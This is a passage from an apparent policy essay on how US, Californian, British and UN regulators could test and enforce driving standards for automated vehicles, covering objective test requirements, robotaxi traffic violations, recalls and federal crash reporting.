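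Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought this definition of "objective" too broad. Miller separated the standard, meaning the limits on injury, from the method of checking it, and saw no reason why the government alone should have to develop the method. Miller warned that the ruling would postpone airbags indefinitely. According to Rhule, NHTSA wrote new dummy specifications and in 1973 created a separate part of the federal code for them.

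The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what would happen to a person, but the court saw no need to rule on that. A test can therefore be objective in the court's sense and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the first reference driver model in UN Regulation 157 gives the same result every time it is run, but it braked later than ordinary drivers in most of the near-crashes on which Olleja and colleagues tested it.

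### Why self-certification needs a repeatable test

Under type approval, a manufacturer and an authority can argue about a borderline result before any car is sold, and the approval settles the matter. An American manufacturer must instead certify each vehicle itself, without prior approval, exercising reasonable care, and faces substantial penalties if the vehicle does not comply. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that without objective tests, a manufacturer cannot know whether its engineers' results will match the agency's.

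In 2016 NHTSA extended this reasoning when it told Google in a letter that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle unless the vehicle could go through the test procedures in the standards. Under this interpretation, a manufacturer could not certify a car without a brake pedal if the test began with a foot on the pedal. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged that the letter had given no substantive reasons and had imposed major restrictions on design.

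The agency is now rewriting such procedures. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal from June. For a car without manual controls, stopping distance would be measured from when the ADS sends its electronic command to brake, instead of when a driver applies force to the pedal. The required distances would stay the same. This test was fairly easy to adapt because it starts after the decision to brake, whereas a standard for driving would have to test that decision as well.

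### What the requirement rules out

The objectivity requirement causes trouble for most of the ways of regulating an ADS.

| Kind of rule | Example | Could it meet the 1972 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule with a number | Stay at least 26.7 metres behind at 60 km/h | Yes, apart from exceptions that need judgement |
| Behaviour rule in general words | Keep an "appropriate" distance | No |
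| Performance test | Stop before hitting a dummy | Yes, if the regulator specifies the dummy and the conditions |
| Careful and competent driver | An examiner judges a drive | No |
| Careful and competent driver | A simulated reference driver sets the pass mark | Yes, but the model may be a poor one |
| Process requirement | An assessor accepts a safety case | No |
| Outcome standard | No more than a stated number of injury crashes | Doubtful |

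An outcome standard is hard to test objectively because, although anyone can count crashes, the count is not repeatable. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles averages 6.7 per 10 million miles, but a fleet with that rate would usually have between 2 and 12 through chance alone. If the limit were eight per 10 million miles, the fleet would exceed it in nearly one such period in four, even if its driving never changed. The manufacturer also has no crash count when it certifies its first car.

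A numerical following distance is easier to defend as objective, provided the instrument measuring it is reliable. If an ADS misjudges the distance to the car ahead, its log may record a lawful gap when the actual gap was too short. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) says it is researching independent "ground-truth" trip recorders for light and heavy vehicles, which could provide a separate measurement.

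The objectivity requirement applies only to safety standards. NHTSA can use other regulations to make companies report crashes or keep documents, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, suggests putting procedural duties in those regulations. The United States could therefore require a safety case, but it could not easily make "a convincing safety case" part of a standard to which manufacturers certify their cars.

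### The carmakers' case for objective criteria

In February 2026 the Alliance wrote to NHTSA about the draft Global Technical Regulation 26, the UN template for automated driving. The Alliance supported adopting it but argued that several provisions could not become American standards as written.

The draft requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance objected that it neither defines the human baseline nor explains how a manufacturer would show that its system matches it. Researchers are still working on a measurable benchmark, and the Alliance thinks that writing the comparison into law too early would create ambiguity. Its objection is a sound reading of American law. A model such as Waymo's NIEON could supply a baseline for some emergencies, but NHTSA would have to choose the model and defend it.

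The Alliance also doubted that the ban on causing collisions would allow objective, repeatable testing. By that same test, its preferred rule, based on unreasonable risk, would be worse than the ban and no better than the "competent and careful" standard. Investigators can often agree on what caused a crash, but no instrument measures whether a risk was reasonable.

Its third objection was to the duty to obey traffic rules. States and cities write those rules, which often call for discretion, so the Alliance says a federal standard cannot simply incorporate them. California's "reasonable and prudent" following distance does call for discretion, but Utah's two-second rule does not. The Alliance adds that there is no practicable way to codify a different software version for every jurisdiction. That shows why NHTSA should not try to certify compliance town by town, but an ADS has to obey local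 law wherever it drives anyway. In 2020 NHTSA had suggested that a federal standard would require manufacturers to design the ADS to follow local traffic law, and the states would go on enforcing that law.

The Alliance wants both objective criteria and flexible methods. These are compatible if flexibility means that manufacturers can choose their own designs. In the airbag case, a consumer group complained that striking down a safety standard because of its test would let a secondary part decide the fate of the whole. The Sixth Circuit replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the main part of the standard, and that each manufacturer could choose how to meet them. Similarly, a standard for autonomous vehicles could specify a braking test and let one company use cameras and another laser scanners.

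But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation also asks for flexibility in how a manufacturer proves compliance. It says assessment methods may need to evolve and may properly differ between kinds of ADS. If each company chooses its own proof, NHTSA cannot repeat a common test, and somebody has to judge whether the different proofs are equally good. The Alliance prefers performance metrics based on driving scenarios, with stated pass marks. These would avoid the problem, but only if the same metrics bind everyone who operates in the same conditions.

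### NHTSA's plans since 2020

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to evaluate four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognising what is there, planning a response and carrying it out. The agency judged a driving standard premature because it would need both a metric that measured the right aspect of performance and a minimum level, and it had neither.

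NHTSA had reason to be careful. In the 1970s it required heavy vehicles with air brakes to stop in far shorter distances than existing ones could, without locking their wheels. Manufacturers had to fit antilock devices that proved unreliable, and some lorries lost their brakes entirely. In 1978 an appeals court threw out the requirements as neither reasonable nor practicable. NHTSA usually waits for a technology to mature before requiring it. When it proposed to require electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, 29% of 2006 model-year vehicles already had it.

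In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary scheme, AV STEP, to gather evidence. *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) stated that the data, methods and metrics for automated driving system (ADS) standards "do not yet exist". Participating companies would have submitted an independent assessment of their safety case and reported regularly, and NHTSA would have published much of the information. In return, some would have received exemptions from existing standards. NHTSA stressed that admission would not be an assurance of safety.

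NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Crowell, comments from industry had persuaded the agency that few companies would take part. The Alliance had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the programme to be mandatory. The withdrawal removed one way NHTSA had hoped to collect the data for an objective standard, which the industry itself asks for.

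By then NHTSA had started work on the standard itself, announcing a rulemaking on performance requirements for ADS on 10 March 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency expects the rulemaking to produce one or more federal safety standards, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies.

According to the federal rulemaking agenda of July 2026, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" that a vehicle must demonstrate in objective, practicable and repeatable tests. These are things a driver must be able to do, such as merging or giving way to a pedestrian. Five months earlier, the Alliance had complained that the UN draft used the same term without giving a method of measurement, a pass mark or any indication of who would decide.

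In July, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the new requirements would govern how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. These requirements could be either behaviour rules or outcome standards, depending on what the tests measure. A test of following another car would enforce a behaviour rule if it measured the gap between the cars, but an outcome standard if it measured only whether the car stops without touching the one in front.

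Engineers have done some of the groundwork for objective testing. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* links each competency to key scenarios in the conditions for which an automated driving system is designed. SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines measures of safe driving. However, a measure needs a threshold before it can serve as a standard, and the Congressional Research Service found in March 2026 that there was still no consensus on how to evaluate automated vehicles.

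NHTSA has since announced a partnership with an SAE affiliate to speed up the work. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, in which experts will gather data for the first performance standards. The project is meant to inform a single national standard and, counting from the announcement, would run to 2029. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the rulemaking is at the pre-rule stage and expresses doubt that the present administration will finish it.

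Congress could change the objectivity requirement, since it is in a statute. At the end of June, Inside Global Tech (2026) reported on numerous bills that could create a federal framework for autonomous vehicles and reform the exemption process. A law that accepted an approved safety case instead of certification to a test would avoid the need for an objective test, but it would also give legal force to an assessor's opinion.

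### China's more detailed version

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the more detailed provisions that China plans to add to the UN template are meant to fit its own regulatory system. If they include detailed tests, they would address the Alliance's complaint that the UN text does not specify how much testing is enough. A manufacturer that knows which scenarios it has to pass can plan its work and know when it is done. But it can also concentrate on those scenarios at the expense of others, so China would have to choose, as NHTSA does, between a test that everyone can repeat and one that manufacturers cannot prepare for too narrowly.

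### Tests that software can learn

Suppose a standard tests caution only by having a child-sized dummy run out from behind a white van when the car is 10 metres away, and the car must stop without touching it. Every laboratory can repeat this test, but a developer can also train the software on the same dummy, van and distance until the car passes every time. The result is then weak evidence of how the car would respond to a taller child behind a blue lorry. Ordinary tuning to a known test has much the same effect as fraud of the kind Volkswagen committed.

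Standard equipment makes the problem worse. After 1972 NHTSA had to specify its crash-test dummy closely so that all laboratories would get the same readings. But if every pedestrian dummy has the same shape and moves on the same kind of platform, software can learn to recognise the equipment instead of pedestrians.

A secret test would prevent this, but NHTSA could hardly use one in a binding standard. As NHTSA acknowledged in 2020, due process requires a standard to give reasonable notice of the required performance and how the agency will check it. A company that failed an unpublished test could fairly say it had no way to certify that its vehicles would pass. Secret tests would be easier to defend in consumer ratings, because no company has to certify to a rating. The Alliance itself suggests that NHTSA consider using the agency's rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program, to assess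 ADS against a threshold.

A UN clause forbids a system from unreasonably changing its strategy outside the tested conditions. The clause would not help in the United States, because deciding whether a change is unreasonable requires an opinion.

### Random draws from a published range

A better solution is to publish a range of conditions and let the regulator choose tests within it. NHTSA suggested something similar in 2020, an obstacle course in which the speed, distance, angle and size of the surrogate vehicles and pedestrians could vary. Manufacturers would know the limits of every variable but not the combinations the agency would pick.

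A test with five variables, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 combinations. At 20 tests a day, a laboratory would need almost 14 years to run them all, so it has to test a sample. If a car passes 60 combinations drawn at random, the agency can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 5% of all the combinations.

Whether random testing breaks the rule about identical results depends on how NHTSA words the standard. A car that fails 1% of the combinations has a 55% chance of passing 60 random tests, so two laboratories that each drew their own 60 would reach different verdicts about half the time. If the standard only requires the car to pass 60 random tests, compliance is partly luck. NHTSA could instead require the car to pass at every point in the range, in which case the draw only determines which points the agency tests. Once it finds a failure, it can publish the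 exact conditions so that anyone can repeat the test. This second wording fits the 1972 definition much better, and it resembles Seiniger's proposal to state a requirement for the whole operating range.

The duty to pass everywhere also has to be achievable. No car travelling at 40 km/h can stop for a dummy that appears 5 metres ahead, so the standard would have to exclude such combinations of speed and distance or limit the impact speed instead. The software may be inconsistent. An ADS that stops nine times out of ten under identical conditions has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, so the standard would need to state how many runs it requires and how many failures it allows.

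Random draws would waste many tests on easy cases. The agency could publish weights that make harder cases more likely to be drawn, perhaps using difficulty grades like those that Vass and colleagues developed for cut-ins. It could also spread the draws across types of pedestrian, so that the tests always include wheelchair users and small children.

### Testing caution without defining it

Such a course could even measure caution, if the ADS chose its own speed. When the dummy appears 10 metres ahead, a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in time from 30 km/h. From 40 km/h it hits the dummy at about 30 km/h. The impact speed shows whether the car was going too fast, so the tester does not have to decide what a cautious speed is.

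A car that crawled past everything would also pass, so the standard would need a time limit. Requiring the car to finish a 500-metre street within 70 seconds, for example, would force it to average at least about 26 km/h. Choosing the impact speed and the time limit still involves the same trade-off between injury and delay as writing a rule. But instruments can check both, and a manufacturer can run the course before it certifies the car.

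The weakness of a track test is that software could recognise the course by its dummies and slow down, which would make it look more cautious than it is on the street. When NHTSA develops a standard, it normally buys vehicles independently to test them. It can't do that with a robotaxi that nobody sells, and a company that supplies the car knows that a test is coming. The agency could instead take a car straight from the fleet, and it could vary the test site.

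### One course for very different systems

As NHTSA pointed out in 2020, one ADS may operate only in conditions that another never meets. A low-speed delivery vehicle and a motorway lorry could not sensibly take the same tests. The agency would have to draw each system's tests from the part of the published range that lies within its operational design domain. A manufacturer could therefore avoid difficult tests by declaring a narrow domain, which is acceptable if the car stays within that domain. A car whose maker excludes heavy rain should have to show on a wet track that it refuses to start, or stops safely.

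NHTSA also conceded that no physical course could reproduce the variety of real driving. Simulation could run all 100,000 combinations, but the simulator would then be the measuring instrument, open to the same objection as the dummy's neck. If two simulators model radar reflections from a wet road differently, one may pass software that the other fails. Under the majority's reasoning in 1972, NHTSA would have to specify the simulator closely enough to prevent this, for every kind of sensor a company might use. Under Judge Miller's view, it could have assigned some of that work to the manufacturers, which already have their own simulators.

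Combining virtual and physical objects in one test may be more practical. NHTSA is studying this approach, called augmented reality. A real car on a track could brake for a child who exists only in the data sent to its sensors. This removes the danger and makes the child easy to vary, but the agency would still have to show that the software responds to the artificial data as it would to a real child.

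The July agenda also includes plans for metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes associated with each competency. These would address the question the court left open in 1972, whether a repeatable test measures the right thing. To find out, NHTSA would have to compare test results with crash records for several systems, including some that do well on the test course and some that do badly. Few companies have driven enough miles for their injury rates to be reliable, and once the standard is in force, the systems that fail should no longer be on the road for comparison. The best time to run trial tests is therefore before the standard exists, on the fleets already operating.

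## Enforcing behaviour rules when there is no driver

A car that has passed every test on a track can still run a red light on the road, and somebody then has to notice and act. When a human driver breaks a rule, a police officer who sees it can stop the car and issue a fine, and repeat offenders can lose their licence. These penalties can deter further offences because the person penalised also decides how to drive next time.

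When a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, police have no driver to ticket. In San Bruno, California, for example, a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers. The Miami Herald (2026) wrote that driverless cars had broken the rules of the road and "gotten away with it". In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) found that police and states were still working out how to punish companies such as Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi firm.

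In other ways, a driverless fleet is easier to police than human drivers. Its cars record much of what they do, and one software correction can change how thousands of vehicles drive, whereas a ticket changes how at most one person drives.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California closed part of the gap with Assembly Bill 1777 and regulations from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, the officer must record the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the ADS was engaged.

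After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company must send the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving put people in danger and marked the notice for priority review. A company that misses these deadlines can lose its permit, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

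The notice carries no fine under the rules, but it is useful because the DMV can then demand the car's speed, the commands the ADS issued, and camera footage showing which objects the software was tracking. The DMV can also require the company to identify every similar incident and the software version involved. Unlike a human driver's speeding ticket, a notice based on one officer's observation can therefore lead to a search of the whole fleet's records.

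The California DMV lists notices among its planned new data reports, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a count. Until it does, nobody outside the department can tell whether officers use the notices much or whether the notices have changed any company's software.

### What a parking ticket costs a fleet

Parking enforcement never depended on finding a driver, so it offers some evidence of how fines affect a fleet. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports figures that the news site Gazetteer SF obtained. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026.

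The fleet grew over the same period, so these numbers don't show that each car parks worse than before, but fines have not stopped the practice. Fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket and $12,000 a week. Waymo pays through a city programme for fleets and says it is working to improve its parking.

A company can treat traffic fines as a running cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping in a forbidden space saves two minutes, worth $1 to the company, and that one such stop in 200 leads to a $115 ticket. The expected fine is about 58 cents per stop, so the company saves money by stopping there. A human driver might make the same calculation, but most people also dislike being caught. The software that chooses a stopping place takes tickets into account only if an engineer gives them a weight in its calculations.

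One short stretch near Pier 39 accounted for 577 of the tickets. A person who kept getting tickets at one address would probably stop parking there. Waymo could presumably have marked the stretch as forbidden on its map. A penalty for each breach leaves that decision to the company, whereas a regulator with power over the software could have asked for the change after the first few dozen tickets.

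### Taking a fleet off the freeway

California can impose a much heavier sanction, and did so in November. Waymo's June recall over freeway construction zones followed 13 incidents in April and May, all in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had a software update, then returned them.

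The update did not end the problem. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On 10 November, a video spread of another Waymo car that appeared to be trying to pass highway patrol cars as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. The next day, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

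Waymo pointed out that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collision or injury. That fact is the best argument for enforcing behaviour rules, because a car in a closed lane endangers the people working there, and the DMV could act before one of them was hurt. The ban also had far more effect than the fines. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order covers only California.

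But the sanction stops all freeway driving, lawful as well as unlawful, and moves trips onto ordinary streets with more junctions and pedestrians. The rules also allow milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a safety driver in each car. The DMV can impose any of these immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime.

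The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The rules require the company to submit data describing how it has done so, but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Thirteen incidents in two months is about 1.5 a week. At the same mileage, two weeks without an incident would be enough to say with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, though not by how much. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. If those tests cover a tenth of the former mileage, it would take 20 weeks without an incident to reach the same conclusion. Staged closures on a track would show sooner whether the problems had been corrected, provided they closely resemble the ones the cars mishandled.

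### Recalls for the way a car drives

The federal government can't issue traffic tickets, but it can treat a driving behaviour as a defect. An early case involved a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which from October 2020 let cars roll at up to 5.6 mph through junctions where every road has a stop sign. The driver had to turn the feature on, and it worked only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

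Many people slow down at stop signs without fully stopping, and at a clear junction this may do little harm. A car at 5.6 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in less than 2 metres. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to its rolling-stop feature. But state laws require a full stop, and NHTSA considered that failing to make one could increase the risk of a crash. After two meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in early 2022 and removed the feature through an online update.

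The breach was easy to detect because Tesla's engineers had deliberately programmed it and described it in a menu, so nobody had to observe it on the road. Switching the feature off fixed it completely.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo car driving round such a bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars doing the same, and by 20 November the school district had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year.

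Waymo updated its software on 17 November, but this first fix did not eliminate the fault. The district said that at least five of the incidents that month came after Waymo told it of changes. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, one of six that Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts for its fleet up to June. The district counted more than 20 incidents in all, including some after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation in January 2026.

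The software update may still have reduced the rate of breaches. The school district counted breaches but did not know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. Nineteen breaches would be an appalling record over 200 encounters, but over 20,000 it would probably be better than human drivers manage. To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A school district cannot count these encounters, but Waymo can do so from its own records.

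A district police official complained that about 98% of people who get one such ticket never get a second, while Waymo's software did not seem to learn. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet passes far more buses than one driver does and cameras catch only some offenders. But the official is right that the violations should stop recurring, and a recall has to achieve that. Engineers have to find out why the software failed and then show that the new version succeeds, whereas a driver who has paid a fine already knows what to do at the next bus.

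### When the owner picks the style of driving

Tesla's current software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system, so the law treats the human supervising it as the driver, and police can issue that person an ordinary ticket. In October 2025 NHTSA nevertheless opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December the agency had identified at least 80 violations.

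Several of the red-light cases happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla made a change to address the problem. Ticketing individual owners would have been a poor remedy, because the fault was in software their cars shared. Even if one owner braked in time, the next car could still run the light.

Tesla lets the owner choose among driving profiles, and in the same month it reintroduced Mad Max, which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than the other profiles do. NHTSA said it was in contact with the company about the setting, and that the human behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

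A driver who sets ordinary cruise control to 80 in a 65 zone has clearly chosen to speed. A driver who picks a driving profile chooses a manner of driving and learns the speed only when the car reaches it. The company decided how far above the limit each profile may go, and could have capped them all at the limit. The driver could have picked a slower profile or braked. Since either could have prevented the breach, each can blame the other.

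The rolling-stop recall suggests that a regulator can hold the driver responsible for the car's speed on a given day and the manufacturer responsible for offering an unlawful speed at all. Drivers had to choose the rolling-stop setting too, and the feature was still recalled. But cars have always been able to exceed the speed limit, and no federal standard forbids building them that way. NHTSA would have to explain why software that selects an unlawful speed differs from an engine that allows one. A reasonable answer is that the software itself selects the speed, many times a day, in every car on that profile.

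### Who answers in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A person at the controls while the vehicle drives itself cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, this counts as a "traffic infraction", and ministers can act against the company.

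Regulators can issue a compliance notice, which requires the company to take specified steps, for instance to stop the infraction from happening again. They can also issue a redress notice, which requires the company to put right the loss or inconvenience it has caused other people. They can impose a monetary penalty, up to a maximum set by later regulations, and vary, suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation. It is also a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

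A compliance notice suits software better than a fine does, because it governs future drives. A regulator with this power could have responded to the tickets at Pier 39 by ordering Waymo to stop using that stretch of kerb. It is unknown how often ministers would use it. The government closed its call for evidence on enforcement, data collection and incident investigation on 5 March 2026 and had published no response by late July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Passenger pilots can begin before the full system exists, under a permit scheme in force since 15 May.

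### How much tolerance to allow

Human drivers rarely obey traffic law exactly, and police rarely require it. Guidance to British police suggests taking action against speeding at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The margin allows for speedometer errors and for drivers being unable to watch the dial all the time. Software has less need of the second allowance. If a regulator publishes a tolerance for machines, a developer can treat it as the real limit and program the car to drive at 34.9 mph in every 30 mph zone.

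Some rules would be unworkable without a tolerance. Suppose a car at 60 km/h aims for a gap of 27 metres, just above UN Regulation 157's minimum of 26.7. If the car ahead slows by 1 km/h, the gap falls below the minimum in about a second. A log would show frequent breaches that posed no danger. The car could aim for 30 metres instead, but then the minimum in practice would be longer than the one in the regulation.

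A workable rule could count a breach only when the gap to the vehicle ahead stays below, say, 90% of the minimum for more than three seconds. This would allow for normal variation in traffic while still identifying a car that habitually follows too closely. Stop signs and red lights need much less tolerance, so the regulator could reasonably require exact compliance.

California requires a manufacturer to certify that its automated driving system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. The exception lets a car cross a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. But the manufacturer can also cite it to defend almost any violation, and only the manufacturer's data can show whether the software was avoiding a hazard.

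### Rules that change from town to town

The same certificate covers local law. A company must update its ADS by the day any change to the code or a local ordinance takes effect, and California has nearly 500 cities. A firm that already maps every street it uses can do this, but nobody sends it the changes in machine-readable form. The AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, asked NHTSA to consider requiring a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones, construction zones and temporary restrictions.

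California has built one such channel for emergencies. An official can send companies a message marking out an area, and the companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says a company whose cars break this rule may have its permit restricted or suspended. The rule is very easy to enforce because the boundary is exact, the message is timestamped and every car tracks its own position. The same method would work for planned roadworks if road crews recorded closures reliably.

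Some cities want to write the rules as well as transmit them. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports that local transport officials called for more control over how autonomous vehicles operate after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. Local officials know their stations and crossings better than the state does. But each local rule is another that a company can get wrong, and a car may pass through several cities on one trip.

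### What an officer can and cannot see

An officer who sees a car illegally swerve over a line may not know why it did. The officer can ask a human driver, but a robotaxi's remote staff may know no more than the officer about why the software acted as it did, even though California requires them to answer calls within 30 seconds. It can also be hard to tell from outside whether the ADS was engaged. The officer's notice is best understood as a report of what happened, with the explanation to come from the company's records.

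Officers also notice the breaches they happen to see, which are often trivial. The most common offence among Waymo's parking tickets was stopping in spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, which accounted for 2,038 tickets. Blocking a bike lane is worse because it pushes cyclists into traffic, but both offences lead to tickets that take someone time to handle. Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If the rate per car stayed the same, every kind of minor breach would become five times as common.

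California's priority mark helps to separate dangerous driving from other violations. The AAMVA also suggests a central repository of violations, with graded responses ranging from a notice to the manufacturer to temporary restrictions. Similar reports from ten towns may reveal a fault that each police department would have dismissed as an isolated incident. Each report would need to include the software version and the miles driven. Without the mileage, the largest fleet would tend to look like the worst offender.

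### Searching the vehicles' own records

Supporters of behaviour rules can answer most objections about enforcement by pointing out that autonomous vehicles record their drives, so a program could check every drive against the rules and find breaches that no officer saw. Human drivers would not accept such surveillance, but monitoring a fleet this way would need no new hardware. California already requires something similar. A company applying for a deployment permit must report every braking event that meets the state's definition from the previous 12 months of testing, which in practice means searching its logs.

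How well this works depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the program needs | Would the car's own log show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fully at a stop sign | Speed and the position of the line | Yes, if the ADS or its map registered the sign |
| Obey the speed limit | Speed and the limit in force | Yes, unless a temporary limit is missing |
| Keep a minimum gap | Speed, gap and the time of the last cut-in | Yes, if the sensor measured the gap correctly |
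| Stop for a school bus | Whether the red lights were flashing | Only if the ADS recognised them |
| Stay out of a closed lane | Which lanes were closed at the time | Only if the ADS recognised the closure or the road crew recorded it |

A log records the world as the ADS perceived it, so it shows breaches that the software was designed to commit, such as speeding or rolling through a stop sign. But if the software fails to recognise a bus's flashing light, the log shows the vehicle lawfully passing a parked bus. Automated checking would have found Tesla's rolling stops quickly, but could have missed some of the Austin cases, which were discovered because the buses had their own cameras. The worst breaches often involve such recognition failures. To find them, a regulator would have to keep using police reports, roadside cameras and complaints from the public, or rerun the stored camera footage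 through recognition software that the manufacturer did not write.

The program also has to contain a precise version of each rule. Engineers at two companies interpreted the same Nevada rules differently, and "reasonable and prudent" cannot be defined exactly. Automated checking therefore works better for numerical rules, and an authority that relied on it might neglect the others.

The volume of data is manageable. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, which takes 267,000 hours at an average of 15 mph. A 200-byte record can hold the car's speed, its position, the gap ahead and the state of the traffic signal. Ten such records a second would add up to about 2 terabytes a week, which fits on one hard drive. Video would take far more space, so a company could keep it only for moments the program flags. Reviewing false alarms would cost more than storing the data. One false alarm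 per 1,000 miles would mean 4,000 a week, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about nine people full time.

Current rules don't ensure that companies keep this data. California's deployment rules require a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must preserve that data for three years. The rules don't require the same for drives that end without a collision, which include most drives in which a vehicle breaks the law. The DMV can demand records after a notice, but the company may no longer have them. Requiring companies to keep the small log for every mile, perhaps for 90 days, would close most of this gap.

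Companies have fair objections to handing over complete driving logs. A robotaxi's log shows where its passengers live and whom they visit, and details of how the car responds could help a competitor. The authority could instead write the checking program and have each company run it on its own servers. Each company would report the breaches, the number of times each rule applied and the software version. Inspectors would then request the full records of randomly chosen drives to check whether the program had missed anything.

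Such audits are necessary because the company would otherwise supply all the evidence against itself. In October 2023, for example, a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi firm owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise later admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. California's current rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, but the DMV must first discover the misrepresentation.

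## Enforcing outcome standards after deployment

Hidden crashes also undermine an outcome standard, because a regulator that limits injury crashes per million miles has to know about every injury crash. It has to know how many miles the fleet drove and, if the limit covers only crashes that the ADS caused, what caused each one. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the regulator needs a penalty that fits the size of the excess. The United States has no such limit for automated driving, but its national crash reporting system gives an idea of how much of this information a regulator can get.

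### What companies must report

Until 2021 NHTSA learned of crashes involving automated driving from news reports, police referrals or companies that chose to tell it. That year it issued the Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report such crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

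A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This window covers crashes in which the system handed control to a human just before impact. The company has five days to report if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Milder crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is probably less than that, the company reports only crashes in which its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

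The same five-day rule applies to Level 2 systems, except that towing alone does not trigger a report, and no monthly reports are required. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* lists several earlier requirements that the amendment relaxed.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
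| Minor ADS crashes | Report all of them | Report those that meet the damage or collision criteria |
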